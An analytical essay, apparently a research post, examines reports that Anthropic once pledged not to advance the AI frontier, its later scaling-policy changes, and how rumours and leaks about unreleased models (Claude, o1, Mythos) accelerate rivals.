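Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reported the firmest version of the promise, a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His post is no longer online, but other people copied the phrase. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 forum post about a later Anthropic model, repeats it but calls it an impression that Amodei had given Moskovitz, and notes that Anthropic had made no hard public commitment.

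Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gwern understood that Anthropic would spend heavily on scaling and create models "at or pushing the frontier" for safety research. But it would "only release access to second-best models", and would catch up only after another company released something better, so that it could stay competitive without contributing to a race.

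Gwern thought that the releases of Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. This is weak evidence of restraint, because outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was holding back a stronger model or had nothing better to release. The best evidence is that Anthropic had the first Claude in 2022 but did not release it until after ChatGPT.

Moskovitz remembered Anthropic making a commitment, while Gwern remembered a policy, which a company can change without breaking a promise. Gwern had seen Moskovitz's report before writing, so the two accounts are not fully independent. In November 2025, a critic of Anthropic added, without naming a source, that Nishad Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh was an executive at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had also invested early in Anthropic.

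### What depends on "with a launch"

The phrase "not advancing the frontier" could refer to two different promises. Let R be the released frontier just before a launch, E the existing frontier just before a company finishes training a new model, and ε the largest improvement that doesn't count as meaningful.

Launch rule: release a model m only if c(m) ≤ R + ε

Training rule: train a model m only if c(m) ≤ E + ε

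If ε is 5 points in the earlier example of two labs, Lab A breaks the training rule by a wide margin when it secretly finishes its model in March. It could still keep the launch rule for years while its staff used the model every day. It breaks that rule only in October, when it releases the model and the best public one scores 115.

In June, Lab B trains and releases its model scoring 115. This breaks the launch rule because the model scores 15 points higher than anything the public has, but it doesn't break the training rule because Lab A's secret model scores higher still.

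Gwern's version of the policy only makes sense with the launch rule. A company that plans to build models beyond the frontier would break a promise not to advance the existing frontier the first time its plan succeeded. It could promise only to match the best existing model, but it would not know where to stop, since its rivals have unreleased models too. The launch rule is much easier to follow and to check.

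Neither "meaningfully" nor "launch" has an exact meaning, though. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might see Claude 3 as a small advance in the public state of the art, compared with the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the allowance for small advances applies to each launch separately, a company could raise the released frontier by 5 points every month, or 60 points a year, without breaking the rule.

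It is also unclear whether a limited release counts as a launch. The limited release of Mythos Preview did not advance the released frontier, but rivals learned from it that the model existed. Someone who wanted the promise in order to prevent a race would probably object to such a release, even though it arguably complies with the words Moskovitz remembered.

Some critics objected to the marketing of Claude 3 for a similar reason. They were unsure how far ahead the model was, but Anthropic had publicly claimed to be leading, and they argued that nobody could enforce a commitment not to advance the frontier if the company's own claims didn't count as evidence against it. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so the company's claims may be nearly all the evidence they have.

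### What Anthropic said in public

No public statement by Anthropic contains the rule that Moskovitz or Gwern described. The statements that come closest limit several different things.

On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't try to build models "way bigger" than those of other organisations, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Unlike the launch rule, this would restrict what the company trains, including models it never releases. The restriction is loose, since a model can be more capable without being much bigger. Amodei also presented it as his view of what the company should do.

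In *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This was a reason for not publishing research, though critics later quoted it as if it were a promise about models. It also concerns the speed of progress rather than the level of either frontier.

A passage in the same essay resembles the launch rule more closely. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it. It said it had now begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. Anthropic therefore compared its unreleased model with the released frontier in deciding when to launch. But it was describing one decision and did not say it would decide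 the same way next time.

A commenter in the discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* said an Anthropic employee had recently told them that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but "not at the actual front". Yet Claude seemed to be ahead of the models available to the public when Anthropic began releasing it. The commenter tentatively suggested that Claude was better than the public models but no better than the ones other companies kept private. If so, the release advanced the frontier of public models while keeping Anthropic behind the frontier of all existing models, which is the reverse of the arrangement Gwern described.

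In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for developing stronger models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) summarises the policy's main commitment as pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever the company's ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures required for them. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic called work with frontier models "an essential ingredient" in finding new ways to reduce AI risk.

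When Anthropic updated the policy in 2024, it described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic took catastrophic harm to mean something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This commitment covers unreleased models, but it depends on how dangerous a model is, not on how it compares with other models. The strength of its safeguards determined whether Anthropic could train or release a model, even if that model was the best in the world. The 2023 policy also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, so that a rival's dangerous release would not excuse one by Anthropic. Under the policy that Gwern described, by contrast, a rival's release allowed Anthropic to release something similar.

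### What other people remembered

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its alignment methods, wrote in March 2024 that, by contrast, he never had the impression before joining that the company would avoid advancing the state of the art. As he understood it, the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He later added that he had talked regularly with senior staff before joining and had never heard any of them make the promise.

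Hubinger's account conflicts with the idea of a general promise about the frontier, but much less with Gwern's report, since a company that advances capabilities for safety research and releases models carefully might well hold back its best ones. The two accounts differ mainly on whether "carefully" meant a rule about second-best models or a judgement in each case.

Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. Hubinger disputed this description after seeing the employee's words in private. He thought the employee was referring to the same general talk about careful releases, which he had always taken as thoughts about strategy, not commitments.

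One commenter asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. This is strong evidence about the policy at the time of the question, but we can infer little from it about October 2022, and nothing about what Amodei had told investors.

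Several employees told a critic that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, but that it might have been something the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. They called it a "de facto" strategic priority. This answer is easier to reconcile with the earlier reports. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds had also said that Anthropic wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or race dynamics.

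### Why the accounts differ

The critic who had spoken to these employees later listed some possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei might have communicated poorly. He might also have changed his mind, been confused about his own intentions, chosen reassuring but vague words on purpose, or lied.

Some people may have read too much into Anthropic's statements, since those who hope a company will be careful can mistake a plan for a promise. One commenter argued that LessWrong users are especially prone to this, and that they were treating a single remark about what Anthropic "wished" as a solemn promise. A critic replied that two people as different as Moskovitz and Gwern had both got the same impression from Amodei, and that others had got it from employees. Wishful thinking could easily produce a vague belief that Anthropic would stay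 behind, but it seems less likely to produce an account as specific as Gwern's, in which the company planned to build the best models and sell the second-best.

Poor communication explains more of the evidence. Hubinger thought the confusion was an honest miscommunication that had grown as people passed it on. A sentence about launches can easily turn into one about "the frontier" after a few retellings, and the company's own statements referred variously to publications, model size and the public state of the art. But miscommunication doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't correct the confusion. In June 2024, three months after the dispute over Claude 3, a piece titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* still complained that the company had not clarified its commitments.

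The dates fit well with a change of mind. Gwern's conversation took place before ChatGPT, and one commenter inferred from public information that Anthropic had given up the intention in late 2022 or early 2023, when competition intensified. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration, but had done many things "to stay on the frontier" once the situation had changed. The employees' answer is also consistent with a change of mind. If Amodei had presented the original intention as a commitment, abandoning it would still have broken a promise, and nobody in the dispute produced an announcement of the change. Moskovitz's conversation is harder to interpret because its date is unknown, and one commenter asked whether it had come before or after the Responsible Scaling Policy.

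The evidence that Anthropic was deliberately vague is mostly about motive. A reputation for restraint helped the company attract employees and supporters who worried about AI, so it had a reason not to correct their impression. But carelessness would have left the same record, and one defender saw no evidence that the company had cultivated that impression on purpose.

The most serious accusation, that Amodei lied, rests largely on a leaked investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that "companies that train the best 2025/26 models" would get too far ahead for others to catch up. One critic argued that Amodei could not honestly have told investors he hoped for such a lead while telling Moskovitz the company would avoid a meaningful one.

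Gwern saw no direct contradiction, because a company doesn't have to release its best model to be far ahead. Suppose Anthropic and one rival have the two best models on the market, and each is holding back a better one. A newcomer could spend $10 billion on a competing model, only for the other two to cut prices or release what they had held back. Investors would expect this and would not fund the newcomer. Gwern compared this to the chipmakers Intel and AMD, whose unreleased improvements made it dangerous to compete with them.

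Others doubted that Anthropic could have raised billions of dollars while planning never to sell a substantially better product than its main competitor. Gwern answered that investors had already put tens of billions into a start-up that told them to think of their money as a donation. The doubt is still reasonable, because a company that follows the launch rule pays for the best model but earns money only from a weaker one. Following the training rule at least saves the cost of going first.

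How strongly the presentation suggests a lie depends on which promise Amodei made. A promise not to train models beyond the frontier is hard to reconcile with a plan to train the best ones, but a promise only to hold back launches could be consistent with that plan. The surviving words favour the second version, and so also favour the explanation that Anthropic had a real strategy in 2022 and later dropped it. They don't show whether Amodei overstated to investors how firm that strategy was.

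### Competitors return to the policy in 2026

Anthropic's later statements are hard to reconcile with the earlier impression. In a version of its scaling policy that a critic quoted in November 2025, the company wrote of addressing risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability". It did not limit the phrase to models it would not release.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version, which made its restraint depend partly on its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the company's main reason was that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are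 blazing ahead". The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The Edge Singapore reported in February 2026 that, under its new rules, Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Gwern's version of the old policy also made restraint depend on the company's competitive position, since Anthropic would hold back a model that was better than anything its rivals had released. But that policy delayed releases, while the new rules concern development, including that of models nobody outside the company will use.

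A comparison with public models can mislead Anthropic when it decides whether to slow down. It may think it is far ahead when a competitor secretly has an equally capable model. But if it always assumes that rivals are hiding something better, it will never believe its lead is large enough to slow down.

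## What rivals learn from a model they cannot use

Rivals can learn something valuable from a secret model without seeing its weights, its code or a description of its training. If they hear that it can do something no other model can, they know the capability is possible without having to risk as much money to find out themselves. Such news is an existence proof, even if rivals learn nothing from it about how the capability was achieved.

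Physicists faced the same problem in 1939. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* which argues that AI companies guard their secrets far too loosely, recalls a meeting where Leo Szilard presented data suggesting that each nuclear fission releases at least two neutrons. Some of the physicists wanted to continue the research but keep the results from Nazi Germany. German physicists could have learned from this one-sentence finding that a nuclear explosive was worth pursuing, although, as Niels Bohr pointed out, it did not prove that anyone could build one. Similarly, news about an AI model often raises a rival's estimate of what is feasible without proving it.

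### From a rumour to an earlier model

When a rival hears that another lab has reached a capability with some approach, it becomes more confident that the approach works. If it is now confident enough, it moves money, chips and staff to the approach and reaches the capability sooner than it would have without the news. The news doesn't speed up the rival if the rival doesn't believe it, lacks the resources to try the approach or was already trying it.

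Suppose success is worth 10 to a rival and an attempt costs 3. If the rival thinks the approach has a probability p of working, its expected gain from an attempt is 10p − 3, so the attempt pays when p is above 30%. A rumour now reaches it that another lab has succeeded. Rumours can be false, so suppose one like this has a 60% chance of appearing if the approach works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The rumour is then six times likelier if the approach works, and by Bayes' rule the rival should multiply its odds by six:

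p_after / (1 − p_after) = 6 × p_before / (1 − p_before)

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rumour turns them into 6 to 4, which is 60%.

| Estimate before the rumour | Expected gain before | Estimate after the rumour | Expected gain after | What the rival does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −2.5 | 24% | −0.6 | Stays out, for now |
| 20% | −1 | 60% | +3 | Starts investing |
| 80% | +5 | 96% | +6.6 | Nothing new, since it was investing already |

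Only the rival that started at 20% changes its decision. This particular rumour would tip any rival that started between about 7% and 30%.

In the 2023 discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, someone argued that information about unreleased models will leak, and that knowing something is possible is usually most of the secret. This fairly describes the rival at 20%. The rival at 80% fits the opposite point, also raised in that discussion, that there is so much hype about AI that other people will try the same things anyway, so leaks may not make much difference.

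Both claims can be true, because the same lab can be 80% confident that one approach will work and 20% confident in another. The leading labs already spend as if they expect larger models to be better, so they learn little from a rumour that another large model turned out well. They may be much more sceptical about an unusual training technique, and a rumour that it works could lead them to redirect whole teams.

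The rival at 20% would probably have made the attempt eventually, because attempts get cheaper. It needs the cost to fall from 3 to 2. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the cost of the attempt falls at that rate, it reaches 2 after 4.7 months, which is the time the rumour has saved the rival.

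The rumour also affects the rival at 5%, although that rival still stays out at first. Without the rumour, it would wait nearly 21 months, until the cost had fallen to 0.5. With the rumour, it would wait less than three months, until the cost had fallen to 2.4, so the rumour brings its attempt forward by about a year and a half.

A leak can save rivals more time the longer the developer plans to stay silent about its model. If a lab is going to release the model in three months, its rivals will learn then that it can be built, so a rumour today can bring their decision forward by three months at most. There is no such limit if the lab never intends to release or announce the model, although another lab may make the same discovery in the meantime.

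News of a competitor's success can also discourage a rival. The calculation assumes the prize stays at 10, but coming second may be worth less than coming first. At an estimate of 60%, the attempt is no longer worthwhile if the prize falls below 5. This has probably not deterred many AI companies so far, since several sell similar models and still find customers.

### When success reveals the method

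In the example, the rival knew which approach to fund. The 2023 discussion also considered how much information has to leak before someone else can replicate a result. Sometimes the way to do a task is obvious, and knowing that a lab succeeded is enough. In other cases the lab has found a clever trick. Others can't learn the trick from evidence of the model's performance, though that evidence may prompt hundreds of smart people to look for it.

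The same numbers show why a rival might look for a trick before paying for a full attempt. Suppose the capability depends on an unknown trick, and a rival has a 25% chance of finding it if the approach works at all. After the rumour, its overall chance of success is 60% × 25% = 15%. An attempt that costs 3 loses money at those odds. But the rival could spend 0.5 on looking for the trick first, and pay the 3 only if it finds it:

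Search before the rumour: 0.20 × 0.25 × (10 − 3) − 0.5 = −0.15

Search after the rumour: 0.60 × 0.25 × (10 − 3) − 0.5 = +0.55

The rumour gives a rival enough reason to fund a search for the trick, but not yet the expensive training run. The time this saves depends on how quickly the rival finds the trick, if it ever does.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide some evidence on which case is more common in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of methods a developer keeps to itself. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training computation, release period and developer. For the best models, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. The training computation of the top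 model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that spread across the field made each unit of computation about 7.5 times as effective.

This suggests that developers improved frontier models mostly by using more computing power, which a rival could guess without any leak. But the result for the best models depends heavily on two of them, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and neither was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. The data also end in early 2025, so they provide little evidence about the techniques behind the newest models.

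Private methods mattered more for models behind the frontier. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others. A rival who hears a rumour that a small, cheap model performs surprisingly well therefore has much more to work out than one who hears the same about an enormous model.

Rivals can sometimes work out undisclosed methods quickly. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small team of academics nearly reproduced within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Several labs also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

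If the method is simply more computing power, a rival can know exactly what to do and still be unable to do it. Epoch AI doubts that copying other labs' innovations can make up for having a tenth of their computing power. Even a rival that instantly understood a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. In the example, an attempt that costs a rich lab 3 may cost a poor one more than the prize is worth, in which case the poor lab would not try even if a rumour convinced it that the attempt would succeed.

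### How much GPT-3 sped up its rivals

The best-studied case is GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 that OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier examined how models like it spread from lab to lab in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). Google and DeepMind, separate labs under the same parent company, already had the engineers, data and computing power to build one. They seem not to have done so earlier because they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. They were roughly in the position of the rival at 20%.

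Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up both labs' work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier started from the trend in training computation, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early, then lowered the figure after hearing from people who had worked on large language models. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Gopher, said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Another researcher thought it had probably moved other labs about a year ahead. A former Google engineer found it impressive as engineering but not especially surprising.

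The interval is wide because Cottier knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans. DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, only seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and seems to have been working on Gopher's predecessors before then. If DeepMind was closer to 80% than to 20%, GPT-3 may have changed its plans very little.

Rivals learned much more about GPT-3 than they would from a rumour about a secret model, because OpenAI published a paper on how it had built GPT-3 and let some outsiders use it. Cottier could not separate the effects of insider knowledge, the paper and the hype that followed. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak for about six weeks after the paper, then rose sharply in July when early users posted demonstrations on Twitter. If all three contributed to the six months that Google and DeepMind saved, a rumour alone would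 have saved them less.

The delay before publication is more relevant to unreleased models. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Rethink Priorities concludes that the delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though it gives no figure for the effect. Staying silent for several months can apparently slow competitors, at least when they aren't already attempting the same thing.

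Poorer organisations couldn't act on the news nearly as quickly. The research collective EleutherAI wanted to replicate GPT-3 but couldn't get enough chips, and the first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, didn't come until May 2022. Cottier estimates that the computing power for GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million.

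More recent figures measure how long rivals take to catch up with a model, not how much sooner they do so because they heard about it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) compares closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model. Later, when the best models worked as agents on long tasks, open models took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the catch-up time has halved with each generation.

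These times are measured from a model's release, when rivals can begin to test and distil it, so they probably understate how long rivals would take to copy an unreleased model. They still suggest that competitors have become quicker at turning news of an advance into a working model. A lab that needs only five months to copy an advance gains a great deal from hearing about it three months early.

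### What each kind of leak transfers

A rumour is the weakest form of leak. The table ranks four channels, from weakest to strongest, by how close they bring a rival to having the model itself.

| Channel | What the rival gets | What it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gossip between labs | News that a capability exists, and sometimes a hint about the approach | Most of the method, computing power and a training run |
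| Leaked details of method | Part of the recipe | The rest of the recipe, computing power and a training run |
| Staff who move | Much of the recipe, and experience of what goes wrong | Computing power and a training run |
| Stolen weights | The model | Hardware to run it on |

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in May 2026 that some AI companies are pretty good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that friends at one company often have great gossip about another. Shlegeris guessed that working inside a leading AI company would currently be about as useful as knowing what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now. That estimate is for a well-connected safety researcher who wants to make AI go well, and a competitor looking for training methods might value the same access differently.

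Labs can also be wrong about what their rivals know. OpenAI was initially secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step, but Shlegeris heard that it had wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the technique. By contrast, people at OpenAI and Anthropic did know about an important DeepMind result, the Chinchilla scaling laws, before DeepMind published it, either through gossip or from their own experiments. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data.

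Leaked details of a training method vary enormously in value. Cottier estimated that publishing all of a GPT-3-like model's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, would save a replicator about 8% of the computing cost. OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months, but it would have saved Meta, which had more experienced engineers, only about two weeks. These were details of a method that everyone broadly understood. A technique that rivals don't know could be worth far more, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could give an adversary years of progress.

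An employee hired from a competitor can bring both a technique and the skill to use it. Expertise was the second-largest obstacle to building models like GPT-3, after computing power. Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights. Someone who has trained such models also knows which experiments failed, which companies rarely publish. As Epoch AI notes, people move in both directions, so the leading lab also gains some knowledge from its rivals.

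Stolen weights are at the bottom of the table because a thief needs no training run. If the victim had the best model in the world, the theft doesn't advance the existing frontier, since the copy is no better than the original. But a thief who published the weights would immediately raise the released frontier to that model's level. A thief could also use the model for AI research and build a better one.

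Experienced staff may be worth more than a model's weights to a rival that wants to build the next model, because only some of the training methods can be inferred from the weights. A company that steals a model and learns nothing else has to steal again to keep up when the victim trains a better one.

The channels that transfer least to rivals are also the hardest to close. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but knowledge of its methods is spread across code, documents, screens and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for an attacker to get this knowledge. The experts they consulted rated those that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. At the highest levels of protection, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, which would make it a much less attractive place to work.

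A company that trains a model in secret can hope to keep the weights secret, but it should expect rivals to hear something about the model. This could change if one company pulls far ahead by using its own AI for research. Shlegeris expects that gossip might then dwindle, at a time when two months of foresight would be much more valuable than it is now.

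## Three models that rivals heard of before release: Claude, o1 and Mythos

Rivals have heard about an important model before its release at least three times: Anthropic's first Claude in 2022, OpenAI's o1 in 2023 and Claude Mythos in 2026. The rumour about Claude probably led a rival to release a competing product sooner. The rumour about o1 had little visible effect until the model came out ten months later. In response to news of Mythos, rivals quickly changed what they sold and to whom, but OpenAI's next model was already well under way.

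### Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training a chatbot in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile of the company, that Dario Amodei found the model far more powerful than anything he had seen. He kept it for internal safety testing because he didn't want to trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic dates the first version of Claude to that spring, so there were probably several versions by the summer.

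About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in a hurry. In mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot fast, as Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times column. The company had been working towards GPT-4, but it updated a chatbot built on an older model and released it on November 30. Willison, summarising the column, wrote that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by other companies. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that OpenAI acted on rumours of an Anthropic chatbot and launched ChatGPT within two weeks. Anthropic had no plans for an imminent release.

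OpenAI learned from this rumour, or thought it did, that a competitor might reach the public first. It already had a good chatbot that it hadn't released, so it didn't need the rumour to know that one was possible. Such news can change a launch date, but two weeks is far too short to change any research.

OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to Anthropic. According to Roose, executives hoped that feedback on the older model would help them improve GPT-4. Google might also have upstaged OpenAI, since it had demonstrated its chatbot LaMDA in 2021. Only Hao singles out Anthropic, and OpenAI might have hurried even without Claude.

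Even if Hao is right, Anthropic's defenders can still reply that OpenAI chose to launch ChatGPT. Amodei told the story in much this way on a podcast in 2026. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said that Anthropic had waited, that "someone else did" release a model, and that Anthropic then felt free to release its own because the arms race had started.

This is a good reply to anyone who blames Anthropic for the launch, but a weaker reply to the claim that training Claude sped up the field, because one company's actions can influence what another freely chooses to do. A developer that expects rumours to spread can also expect competitors to react to them.

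Amodei also said on the podcast that the world probably "gained a few months" from the decision. Whether it did depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it was ready in the summer, the excitement might have begun about three months before ChatGPT, so withholding the model gained up to three months. But if Anthropic had never trained Claude, there would have been no rumour, and OpenAI might not have offered a chatbot until it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By that comparison, training Claude brought the race forward by up to three and a half months. So training the model may have done harm, even if withholding it did less harm than releasing it would have done.

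Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI by withholding Claude, and Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from the Georgetown University think tank CSET on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable, treated this kind of cost as useful evidence. It makes the decision a costly signal, which is an action that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Any company can say it cares about safety, but Anthropic held Claude back until a competitor had a similarly capable product, and so gave up revenue it could not recover later. The paper contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off elsewhere. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

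Competitors couldn't see this signal when it mattered, because Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI heard in November that Anthropic had a chatbot, it apparently did not hear the reassuring news that Anthropic meant to hold it back. Anthropic could have announced its decision earlier, but that would have confirmed that the chatbot existed.

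Amodei has been less sure about the decision than his admirers. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut." He compared his position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The comparison fits the events only loosely, because in the standard version neither prisoner knows what the other has chosen, whereas OpenAI seems to have acted on a wrong guess about what Anthropic was about to do.

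### Q* and o1

In November 2023, in the same week that OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, news outlets reported that the company had made a breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). The system could reportedly solve some school-level mathematics problems, and some staff thought it was a step towards far more general AI. In summer 2024, press reports said that Q* had been renamed "Strawberry". OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that Strawberry had been the company's internal name for the model.

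Rivals therefore had about ten months' warning and a public hint about the method. Metz points out that OpenAI published a paper in May 2023 on training a model to do mathematics by rewarding each correct step instead of just the correct answer. A competitor who read the paper and then the news in November could have made a fair guess at the direction of OpenAI's research.

No rival released a comparable model during those ten months. Anthropic and Google did advertise the "reasoning" skills of their models, but o1 was the first major reasoning model that OpenAI or anyone else sold. Competing reasoning models then arrived in quick succession:

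| Model | Developer | Release | Months after the Q* reports | Months after the o1 preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 2024 | 12 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 13 | 3 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 14 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 15 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 16 | 6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of these to overtake OpenAI on a broad measure. It scores about 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 143 for the full version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024, though the margins of error overlap.

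The dates suggest that rivals responded much more to the release than to the rumour. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, and it hid much of the model's reasoning from users. But once o1 was released, rivals could measure how much better it was at mathematics and programming, see how long it took over hard questions, and study the examples that OpenAI published. Even a few clues like these can rule out many possible training methods.

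The release of o1 also showed that the approach was worth copying. A lab that heard about Q* in 2023 knew that OpenAI was excited about something to do with mathematics, but not whether it would make a useful product. In terms of the earlier calculation, the rumour may have raised a rival's estimate of the chance that the approach would work, but the rival couldn't be sure of that, or of how much success would be worth, until the release.

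Epoch AI has found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If a rival had acted on the Q* reports and released a reasoning model in the spring of 2024, the faster pace might have started several months earlier.

DeepSeek's entry in the table fits this explanation poorly. The Chinese company released its preview ten weeks after OpenAI's, which is very little time to invent a training method, get it to work and build a product. It had been using reinforcement learning to improve its models' mathematics since at least February 2024. It may have started because of the rumours, because of published research such as OpenAI's own, or because the idea was obvious. In the last case, DeepSeek might have released its model at about the same time even if it had heard nothing from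 OpenAI.

Release dates are also weak evidence of when Google and Anthropic first had such models. Either company could have trained one in early 2024 and kept it internal for safety testing, or used it to produce training data for the models it sold. Some people suspected at the time that Anthropic was doing this. In that case, outsiders would have seen no response to the Q* rumour even though there had been one.

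However, Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, heard from a source that OpenAI had wrongly believed its competitors already understood the technique. This account is second-hand, but if true, the competitors were as far behind as they looked, and OpenAI released o1 without realising how much they would learn from it. OpenAI would also have had little reason to keep the technique secret.

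### The Mythos leak and announcement

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for a month when the public heard about it. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft blog post announcing the model, in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic closed the store, blamed human error in setting up its publishing software, and confirmed that some customers were already testing the most capable model it had built.

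In the leaked draft, Anthropic described a new tier of models, larger and more expensive to run than its Opus models, and reported dramatically higher scores than Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Competitors could infer that making the model bigger had improved its performance, which gave them a clue about the method as well as the result. The draft already had headings and a publication date, and Anthropic officially announced the model 12 days after the leak, so competitors gained only a short head start.

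Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced a programme that gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and said that more than 40 other organisations would have access. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, and stated in a footnote to the system card that this decision did not stem from its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

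Google was therefore both a competitor of Anthropic and one of the first outside users of its unreleased model. Anthropic offered the access for defensive security work, but Google could still learn things about the model's abilities that OpenAI had to infer from the system card.

#### What OpenAI did

A week after the announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adjusted to refuse fewer requests about security. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, called the model OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI also expanded a programme, launched in February before the leak, that gave verified users easier access to its models for security work.

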